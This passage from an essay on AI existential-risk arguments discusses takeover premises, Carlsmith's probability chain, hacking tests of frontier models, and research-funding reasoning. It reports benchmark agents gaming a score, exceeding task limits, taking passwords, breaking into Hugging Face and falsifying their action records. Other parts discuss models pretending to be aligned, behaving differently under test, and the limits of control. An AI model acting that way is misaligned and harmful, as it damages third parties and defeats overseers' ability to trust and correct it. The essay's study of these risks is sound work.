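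One weakness of the analogy is that an image model produces typical faces, whereas a powerful agent may search for whatever scores highest by its own standard. Suppose an agent's idea of a satisfied customer matches ours in 999 situations out of 1,000 and greatly overrates the last one. If the agent meets situations at random, it will nearly always please people, but if it searches for the highest score, it will pick the one it overrates. Grace herself mentions another exception, which is that a system that understood its position might pretend to have the right goals until it was free, and its real goals could then be almost anything. Emergent misalignment, in which training on flawed code changed models' behaviour in unrelated conversations, also gives reason to doubt that training errors stay small.

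She also points out that only long-term goals give a machine much reason to take over the world. For example, a player who cares about winning a timed chess game shouldn't use that time to earn money for lessons. This seems right, but short-term goals limit the scale of the harm more than its likelihood, since an agent can steal a company's data in an afternoon.

Grace disputes the third premise by arguing that people owe most of their power to what they share and inherit. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. We should therefore not expect a machine somewhat more intelligent than one person to outdo a whole society. Grace also notes that elephants don't rule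 over gnats despite being more intelligent, and that intelligence competes with other advantages such as money, allies and legal rights.

Developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so it may be fairer to compare the model with an organisation than with one person. Grace partly accepts this comparison because she expects AI systems to absorb recorded knowledge and coordinate better than people do. But she also argues that a machine's earnings would go to its owners, and that people could deny machines rights and positions of trust. If so, how dangerous an AI system is would depend heavily on its access, which people partly control.

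Even a capable machine might not find a takeover worth the effort. Grace writes that controlling the universe would help her find romance, but that it would take far too much effort to consider. A superintelligence would need less effort, but orthogonality and instrumental convergence don't establish whether the effort would be low enough to make a takeover worthwhile.

Finally, she replaces "AI system" with "corporation" throughout the argument. Corporations pursue goals that differ from ours, seek power and can do things that no individual can, so by the same reasoning they should have destroyed the world. One could reply that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or talk to journalists, and that a corporation can't copy its staff overnight. Grace answers, fairly, that the argument should then include these differences, because as it stands it also leads to a false conclusion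 about corporations. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Chaos and a machine's plans

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) argues that a superintelligence could not take control by planning a long chain of events that nobody else could follow. In some stories, such a chain starts when the machine says one odd sentence to its guard, which changes how the guard speaks to the next person he meets. Somewhere in the chain there will be a chaotic process, which no amount of intelligence can forecast for long. For example, neither a person nor a superintelligence can predict the weather more than about ten days ahead, or where a pinball will go after a few bounces.

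The unpredictability of the world therefore protects people from the machine, although the machine's own unpredictability may endanger them. But a machine can sometimes control a process that it can't forecast. In the logistic map, for example, x stays at 0.75 if it starts there, but if it starts at 0.751, it is about 0.19 by the ninth step. Somebody who measured x after every step and nudged it back to within 0.001 of 0.75 could keep it close to 0.75 indefinitely. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust what they do every day.

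Chaos makes cutting off a machine's access a better defence than it would be in the stories, because a machine that has to keep steering events needs continuing access, while a perfect planner would need only one chance to act.

Chaos may also limit an AI system's ability to manipulate people. Brain activity can be chaotic on timescales of less than a second, so the system probably couldn't rehearse a conversation on an exact simulation of the person guarding it. It could still learn what usually works on people, as fraudsters do.

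The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman went further, arguing that intelligence matters most for short-term goals because long-term ones depend on rules of thumb. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, people with AI tools could compete with a superintelligence over the long run. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely, because people are bad at many things that aren't chaotic, and intelligence gives some advantage even where chaos is present. Another possible explanation for the Swedish data is that politicians and executives need other qualities, such as charm.

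### Multiplying the conditions

Critics often object that predictions of catastrophe depend on a long series of conditions, any of which could fail. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calculated the probability of catastrophe by estimating how likely each condition was to hold by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones held.

| Condition | Probability | Running total |
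|---|---|---|
| People can build AI agents that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Agents that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some agents in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
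| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent. The earlier figure is now mainly of historical interest, because it includes a 35 per cent chance that nobody could build such agents before 2070. If we treat the first two conditions as met, his other four probabilities multiply to about 10 per cent.

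Small changes in the inputs change the answer a lot. Lowering every probability in the table by ten percentage points would give 1.6 per cent, while raising each by ten points, with the last capped at 100, would give 12.7 per cent. Reviewers of Carlsmith's work gave answers from far below 1 per cent to more than 75 per cent.

Yudkowsky has warned that multiplying the probabilities of many stages tends to give answers that are too low, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, because Trump had to get through six stages with roughly even odds at each, but Trump won. One cause of such errors is treating related stages as independent. Suppose that making AI safe is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that four things must go wrong for a disaster. Each has a 90 per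 cent chance of going wrong if safety is hard and a 10 per cent chance if it is easy. Overall, each has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying four of these gives 6 per cent. The correct answer is 33 per cent, because the failures tend to happen together in the hard case. Carlsmith's probabilities avoid this mistake in principle because they are conditional on the earlier stages, but few people can reliably imagine that four unlikely things have happened and then judge the fifth.

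Multiplying can also give too high an answer. The list may leave out a condition that would have failed. And damage of a trillion dollars might alarm governments enough to make the next stage far less likely than it looked beforehand. The calculation can help identify which condition two people disagree about, but it can't settle the disagreement.

### What the strongest models can break into

The best recent evidence on ability comes from computer security. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, spent five months building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test in which the models had to take control of the company's research systems without human help. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for models to find, which made the test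 harder.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. This record gives 95 per cent confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78 per cent of the time on the test network.

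*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several reasons the network was easier to attack than a well-defended company. OpenAI's usual safeguards against misuse were off. The network had automatic protection but no security staff, human or AI, who might have noticed the intruder and responded. One of the operating system's built-in defences was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected systems more directly than AISI had intended. But the network had no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that real companies accumulate, both of which often help attackers.

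Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The more capable GPT-6.2 Astra may do better. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. AISI considered its own results consistent with that rating for both Astra models.

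This ability developed quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that in April 2026 a model had only just managed, for the first time, to complete an attack on AISI's small and weakly defended network. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer, so its own experts had failed to predict when this ability would arrive.

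### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provides evidence about whether a model would attack a network uninstructed, which a test that instructs it to attack can't provide. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must use one specified flaw to break into a practice target and retrieve a piece of data. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but hundreds of them communicated through a shared software library and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data.

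Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The attack gave them access to several private database records and private code repositories. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol with some safeguards turned off.

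The agents' apparent motive for attacking Hugging Face was petty: they mainly wanted to find out how the benchmark was scored. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answers without breaking into anything. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to read the record of their actions and disqualify them. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks.

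METR used AI to classify the reasons found in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scoring program or information about it | 97 |
| Finding a solution to the task | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
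| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the very long transcripts.

The agents' behavior fits the theory of instrumental convergence fairly well. Their goal was a test score, and many of them collected passwords, computing resources and access to other people's machines because these might help. Omohundro's expectation that machines would protect themselves fits less well. Agents with little time left repeatedly ran experiments that could end their own runs or ruin their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results, and some pressed others to do the same. This is consistent with the theory if self-preservation matters only as a means, because several of these agents had already judged that they had almost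 no chance of passing.

The agents also knew that they were breaking the rules. According to METR, they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours quickly joined in. Their behaviour shows a consistent tendency, unlike the mostly random errors that the Hot Mess study predicts for advanced AI. But it doesn't amount to 700 independent pieces of evidence, because nearly all the attackers were copies of one model reading the same messages.

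At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small successful falsifications. When the agents wrote about their reasons, they were trying to deceive the scoring program rather than people, but a person relying on the same record would also have been deceived.

The agents gained access through several ordinary weaknesses. The library they used to install software was not designed to keep its users apart. Somebody had left working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet, and the agents took over a computer that a customer of another company was renting. OpenAI had already had a warning on 4 July, when the agents' heavy use of the library caused an outage. It investigated, wiped the library and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were leaving one another messages again a day later.

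### How sceptics read the attack

One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. A reader suggested more simply that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped it do so. This explanation is probably correct, but it offers little reassurance, because it is what Omohundro had predicted and the harm to Hugging Face was the same whether or not the agents had any further ambition.

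Johnson and Verdicchio's question about who put the knife in the robot's hand suggests a different sceptical reading, that the attack would probably not have happened without certain human decisions. People chose a test full of impossible tasks, ran tens of thousands of agents on it at once, removed some safeguards and connected all the agents to the same library. We can use these decisions to work out whom to hold responsible and what to fix first. But the agents obtained access to Hugging Face themselves, and nobody at OpenAI decided to give it to them. A list of what people have connected to an agent therefore no longer shows everything it can reach. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can't guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security controls alone would prevent similar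 incidents.

A third possibility is that the research model was unusual. OpenAI describes it as highly persistent and has since withdrawn it. OpenAI also says that the newer GPT-6 Astra is better at respecting the boundaries of its tasks. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that outside testers still found violations, though these do not rule out an improvement. METR's investigation did not cover how often such behaviour occurs in other settings or whether the agents would have done something worse.

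### How much harm the evidence supports

The Hugging Face attack met all three conditions for the theft of a company's private data. It targeted a real company and happened without anyone's instruction, so danger at this scale is no longer hypothetical.

An attack that cuts off a hospital's computers or a city's electricity would be far more serious. The Zero Energy results suggest that the strongest models have much of the necessary ability, at least against networks that nobody is actively defending. Access varies from one hospital or power company to the next. Harm on this scale doesn't require an AI that wants to hurt people, and there is no evidence that the agents in July wanted to. A criminal who got hold of a model without its safeguards could supply the goal. Agents pursuing a trivial goal could also disrupt something important by accident, as happened when agents overloaded OpenAI's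 library.

The evidence is much weaker for the permanent loss of human control that Grace and Carlsmith discuss. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026. It concluded that AI systems at that time lacked the abilities needed for such an outcome but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. It also noted that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in them, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was.

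Events since February have weakened the report's reassurance about abilities. Hundreds of agents have coordinated and gained access that nobody gave them, and models now break into networks that they couldn't have broken into in the spring. But the agents in July were pursuing a test score and had no apparent plan for after the test. Most of the attackers stopped when something ended their runs, probably by coincidence, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day by cancelling their access. According to OpenAI, agents broke further into its own systems over the following week, so removing them was not always that easy. To disempower humanity, AI systems would have to keep their access for years while governments and companies tried to take it away, and no test or incident has come close to showing that they could.

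## When a possible danger justifies research

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He uses an example from Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so much worse. Similarly, when a patient has chest pain, a doctor will order a blood test on much less evidence than she would need to operate. The test is cheap, she can stop after one result, and it often shows that the heart is fine.

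The research proposed in premise 4 of the complexity argument is like the blood test. Banning a kind of AI system, or imposing a very costly rule, is more like surgery.

### Why research needs weaker evidence than a ban

Suppose a new AI system would bring $100 billion of benefits, but has a 5 per cent chance of containing a hidden flaw that would also do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so releasing the system would bring a net benefit of $50 billion on average. Banning it would bring neither benefit nor damage, so on this evidence a ban would be a mistake.

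If research could reveal whether the flaw exists, the developer would release the system in the 95 per cent of cases where it is sound and withhold it in the rest. That choice would be worth $95 billion on average. The research is therefore worth doing if it costs less than $45 billion, even though the evidence is too weak for a ban and the research would probably find no flaw.

The example assumes that the research always finds the flaw and that somebody acts on the result. The engineer's warning before Three Mile Island did not prevent the accident because it never reached the operators.

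Research is also easy to stop. A funder can pay for a year's work and use the results to decide whether to pay for another. A government can lift a ban too, but people lose the system's benefits while the ban lasts.

### A condition for research to be worth its cost

Research is worth funding on average if

p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability of the harm if nobody does the research, r is the fraction of p that the research would remove, L is the loss and C is the cost of the research. For example, suppose L is $1 trillion and C is $50 million.

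| Probability of the harm (p) | Expected saving if research removes 1% of the risk | Expected saving if research removes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 1% | $100 million | $10 million |
| 0.1% | $10 million | $1 million |

The programme is worth its cost in both cases if the harm has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and in neither if the chance is 0.1 per cent. If the chance is 1 per cent, whether the programme is worth its cost depends on how well the research works.

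The claim that a harm is possible implies only that p is above zero. It could be 10 per cent or one in a trillion. At one in a trillion, the expected saving would be one cent even if the research removed 1 per cent of the risk. The same applies to r, since research that can't reduce a danger wastes money however likely the danger is. A defender of premise 4 therefore needs a lower bound on both numbers. In this example, the research would exactly cover its cost if the chance of harm were 1 per cent and the research removed half a per cent of that risk.

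AI agents have already stolen private data from Hugging Face, so p is clearly not tiny for harm on that scale. For much larger harms, estimates of p depend on expert judgement, which varies enormously. There is some evidence about r, though it is also limited. For example, in the experiments with teams of Claude agents, a safety lead with a written specification removed most of the extra harm on one task.

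### Economists' estimates of what to spend

American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. The economist Charles Jones compares this with the response to Covid-19 in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025). The United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output in response to that disease, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent.

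Jones then accounts for how effectively spending reduces the risk. In his main example, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. He calculates that the United States should spend 15.8 per cent of its output each year on reducing the risk for those ten years. He also ran 10 million simulations with other assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones recommends spending at least 1 per cent of output, or more than $310 billion a year.

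These figures seem too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending a full year's output, about $85,000 per person, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. In the model, Jones appears to count the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If we count the full cost, even the first dollar is not worth spending in his main example. It would be worth spending only if the extinction risk were about 2.5 per cent or more. The median estimate in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites is higher, at 5 or 10 per cent depending on the question.

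Premise 4 requires much less than a share of national output, and a small programme is much easier to justify. The first researchers in a field can often work on its easiest problems, whereas in Jones's formula the first billion dollars achieve hardly more than the thousandth. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so a $1 billion programme would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of all of them dying by one in 3.4 million.

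Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar conclusion to Jones's in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They calculate that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even with the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Actual spending on AI safety is close to zero per cent of world output. But their calculation assumes that the payment removes the risk completely, so it estimates the value of a complete solution without showing whether research would find one.

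### Pascal's mugging

Many people distrust arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. In a simplified version, a stranger without a weapon demands $10 and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if you refuse. You think there is one chance in a quadrillion that he can do it. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is still $10,000, so it seems you should pay. If you decide his threat is a million times less likely, he can threaten a million times as many people.

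One answer is that you have no more reason to think refusing will cause the massacre than to think paying will, so the two possibilities cancel out. Similarly, our ignorance about an unpredictable machine gives us no more reason to expect a disaster than a cure.

The mugger's argument is bad because no evidence supports his probability, so he can always offset a lower one with a bigger threat. A small probability can still justify acting when there is evidence for it. A seat belt is very unlikely to save your life on any one trip, but wearing it is sensible because accident records show roughly how much it helps.

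Price argues that the mugging has little to do with AI, because researchers' probability estimates for an AI disaster are far from tiny. He also advises listening to the experts who raise a concern. The space shuttle's record supports that advice. After the loss of *Challenger*, NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of disaster, while engineers who spoke to the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100 launches. The whole programme had two fatal accidents, including *Challenger*, in 135 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' figure. The advice is harder to follow for AI, where leading experts disagree.

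Price's reply also covers only the probability of the disaster. A research project could address a likely disaster and still have almost no chance of preventing it. If its supporters argue that extinction would be so bad that any chance of helping is worth the money, they are reasoning as the mugger wants his victim to, and the same argument could justify any project.

### The precautionary principle

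In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), the essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb and his colleagues propose a stricter rule. If an action is suspected of risking severe harm to public health or the environment in general, nobody should take it unless it is almost certainly safe. They apply this rule only to ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction. For other risks, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

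They treat ruin differently because nobody recovers from it, so small risks of it add up. A one in 10,000 chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but taking that chance 10,000 times brings the probability of ruin to 63 per cent, and taking it 50,000 times brings it to over 99 per cent.

According to Taleb and colleagues, nuclear power on a small scale needs only ordinary risk management, because an accident would be local and experts have studied the dangers thoroughly. They think the precautionary principle applies to genetically modified crops, because the crops can spread and nobody could recall them. Their judgement about the crops is much disputed, which shows how much the principle's application depends on what counts as a risk of ruin.

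Their paper does not cover AI, but the same distinction applies. A chatbot that gives one person bad advice does local harm. A flaw in a model that runs hospitals, banks and power stations could do damage everywhere at once, though people might still be able to repair the damage. Permanent loss of human control would be ruin. The principle would forbid building any system that might cause such a loss, which goes far beyond the research proposed in premise 4.

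Taleb and colleagues also treat ruin as infinitely bad, so any real probability of it outweighs any benefit. Anyone could then exploit the principle by inventing a threat of ruin, but Taleb and colleagues allow us to treat some probabilities as practically zero. For example, life on Earth has survived trillions of small natural variations, so we can ignore the possibility that scratching your nose will end it. A new technology has no such record, so somebody still has to decide whether a suspicion about it is serious, and the principle gives little help with that.

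The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in 2003 that the precautionary principle can forbid every option. Approving a new medicine may kill some patients, but refusing it may kill others whom it would have saved. If we must avoid every step that might do serious harm, we can neither approve the medicine nor refuse it. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others, partly from a mistaken belief that nature is benign.

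Taleb and colleagues answer that their version doesn't cause this paralysis. Crossing the road is risky, but one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to the rest of humanity, so the principle doesn't apply. They give a similar answer to supporters of golden rice, a crop modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency. Forgoing it could harm malnourished children, but there are other ways to provide the vitamin, and Taleb and colleagues think a local benefit can't justify a risk of global ruin. They rely on nature's long record of survival and don't assume that nature is kind.

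Their reply works when only one option carries a risk of ruin. With AI, both options may carry that risk. A very powerful system might end human control, but without it people might fail to stop an exceptionally deadly pandemic. If both outcomes are infinitely bad, we can't use the principle to rank them and still have to compare probabilities.

Research can improve that comparison without committing to either option. It also fits a milder version of the principle, found in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

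### Whether it is too early

In 2015, the AI researcher Andrew Ng reportedly compared worrying about existential risk from AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The computer scientist Michael Littman made a more detailed objection the same year, which Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote. He did not object to raising awareness or exploring possibilities, but he thought that designing specific safeguards against machines nobody understood was like "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars".

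Littman's objection is about r. If researchers don't know how a dangerous system will work, their safeguards probably won't fit it. This was a reasonable concern in 2015, when no AI system could write a working program from a description or carry out a long task on a computer.

The standard reply to Ng, which Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also quote, is that nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies were already spending heavily on more capable AI. A closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy add that safety methods may take longer to develop than the systems that need them. For example, if a danger is fifteen years away and the remedy takes twenty years to find, research needed to start five years ago.

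Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025) still held that there was "plenty of time". It argued that progress had slowed and that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Both claims are out of date, since scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have kept rising and agents now do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies.

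Littman's objection doesn't apply to today's agents, because they already exist and can be studied. Researchers can fine-tune a real model on flawed code, see what else changes and test a repair. They can also study agents that have broken out of a test. His objection is still relevant to safeguards for a superintelligence, which may work very differently from current models. But researchers can now at least check whether a safeguard works on the most capable systems available, and whether it becomes less effective as those systems improve.

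### Whether it distracts from present harms

Brookings also argued that researchers and policymakers with limited resources should spend most of their time on more urgent harms. It accepted that research on misalignment should continue, since work on today's misaligned models might give clues about later dangers. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* went further and urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already doing harm.

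Researchers have tested this objection's claim about public attention. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The participants then rated possible effects of AI.

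Reading about existential risk made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they remained more worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The only sign that it distracted them from these harms came in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment.

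Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also find that immediate harms, such as threats to jobs, relationships and mental health, concern people more than extinction does. They argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action. If so, the warnings are unlikely to be diverting much public energy from other causes.

These studies measure opinion, and governments and funders might behave differently. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found little sign of distraction in legislation either. California's governor, for example, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The paper also cites evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as concern about existential risk rose, and that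 AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding. This evidence doesn't rule out that present harms would have received even more attention without the talk of extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased and abusive text from training data may reduce a present harm while doing little about existential risk, and researchers can't spend the same hours on both. The cost C should therefore include the good that the money and people would otherwise have done. If spending $50 million on correcting biased medical software would do $150 million of good, a safety programme that takes that money has to do more than $150 million of good to be worth it.

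Growiec and Prettner note that safety spending is tiny even compared with the AI industry's own research budget, so a safety programme could grow a great deal by taking money from developing new models, without taking any from work on bias. Some research also helps with both present and possible future harms. A method for keeping agents within their permissions would protect a company's data today and might also help control much more capable agents later.

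### Whether safety work could backfire

One objection to safety work is that it might make a disaster worse. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) illustrate this in *AI Safety* with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if you give it to her, she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

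Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI safety will certainly fail at some point. (They count as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

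It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to all safety measures, though. Sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, doesn't make them more dangerous later.

A small model shows when the argument works. Suppose a failure in the first year would do 1 unit of damage, and that the potential damage grows by 20 per cent a year as AI becomes more powerful. The table gives the expected damage from the first failure if the danger never ends and if it ends after ten years, perhaps because researchers have found a lasting solution.

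| Chance of failure each year | Danger never ends | Danger ends after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 1.63 |
| 5% | No upper limit | 0.97 |
| 1% | No upper limit | 0.24 |

If the danger never ends, cutting the chance of failure from 50 to 25 per cent doubles the expected damage, as Cappelen and colleagues would predict. If the danger ends after ten years, the same cut still increases the expected damage, but reducing the chance to 1 per cent lowers it by about four-fifths. Moderately good safety can therefore be worse than poor safety, but very good safety is better than both if the danger lasts only a limited time.

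Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, and that preventing every disaster requires a precision that causing one does not. Even if safety usually stayed ahead, a brief lapse could be catastrophic. Aviation gives optimists some support, since flying became much safer even as aircraft became more complex. But a plane crash can't kill many more people than are on board, and the harm from AI may have no comparable limit.

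Mitigators reject the second premise because they think people can prepare to limit the damage when a failure comes. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures like developing antiviral drugs. But they doubt that such measures could keep up with very powerful AI, partly because some damage, such as deaths, can't be undone.

Holists reply that later failures matter too. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first successful attack will kill fifteen times as many people, but saving it is obviously right. Cappelen and colleagues agree about this case but doubt that AI resembles it, because an early disaster might prompt people to prevent a later one. It might, but then their conclusion depends on how people would respond to a disaster, which the four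 premises don't cover.

*AI safety a climb to armageddon*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the paper by Cappelen and colleagues overlooks the main safety measure that people such as Yudkowsky propose, which is to stop developing more powerful AI, like asking the climber to come down. Cappelen and colleagues needn't disagree, since they mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument.

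Safety research can help AI development continue, but it can also persuade people to stop. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) suggests that as more people study AI safety and recognize the danger, efforts to build human-level AI may decline, as happened at least temporarily with chemical weapons and human cloning. That would make the third premise false. On the other hand, safety researchers helped develop training on human ratings, which also made chatbots useful enough to sell, and Cappelen and colleagues warn that AI will attract more funding if it seems safe.

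The third premise may therefore be true of only some research. Governments and developers learn from AISI's break-in tests how dangerous a model has become, which gives them a reason to delay it or restrict access. A method that makes agents reliable enough to run a power station might prevent many small accidents but also encourage people to give agents more control. Before funding such a method, funders have reason to ask whether it would still work on the more powerful agents that people would then be willing to use.

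## Whether AI safety needs a research field of its own

A danger can be worth studying without needing its own research field. Lift accidents, for example, did not get their own field because mechanical engineers and inspectors already knew enough to prevent most of them. If safety engineers and computer security researchers can deal with dangerous AI, premise 4 justifies only more funding for them.

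A proposed field should address questions that no existing field answers, have methods that can answer them, and produce results that people outside the field can use.

### How reactor safety became a field

Nuclear reactor safety passes all three. Just after operators stop the chain reaction in a power reactor, radioactive material in the fuel still produces about 6 per cent of the normal heat. In a reactor with a normal heat output of 3,000 megawatts, that is 180 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if the cooling water escapes. In the 1950s, metallurgists understood hot metal and other engineers understood burst pipes, but nobody knew how a whole reactor core would behave without coolant.

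Researchers studied reactor accidents partly by experiment. From 1978, a team in Idaho deliberately let coolant escape from a small working reactor and compared the results with computer forecasts. Other researchers calculated how small failures could combine. A 1975 study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen concluded that small leaks and operators' mistakes deserved more attention than the large pipe break that designers worried about most. Reviewers later found that the study had understated its uncertainty, but the accident at Three Mile Island did involve a small leak and operators' mistakes. Regulators now rely on such calculations, and engineers also use them for spacecraft and chemical plants.

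Reactor safety borrowed most of its tools from older fields. AI safety could do the same, but it needs its own research questions.

### What is new about trained systems

Trained AI systems have no full specification, but this does not by itself justify a separate research field. It is a reason for statistical testing, which other fields already do well. An engineer can check a lift's brake against a stated stopping distance, but nobody has defined "a helpful and harmless answer" precisely enough to check every output of a chatbot. Medicine has a similar problem. Nobody can specify everything a drug should do in every body, so researchers give it to many patients and count the results.

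Statistical testing assumes that a system behaves in use as it did in the test. That assumption holds for a drug, but it may not hold for an AI model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models behaved differently when aware of being tested or overseen. As training by reward continued, models could also come to favour what a grader would prefer over what users had asked for.

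Products other than AI models have also behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. Researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software on purpose, so investigators could look for the instructions and question the people responsible. But an AI model can pick up similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it, and there may be no instruction to find.

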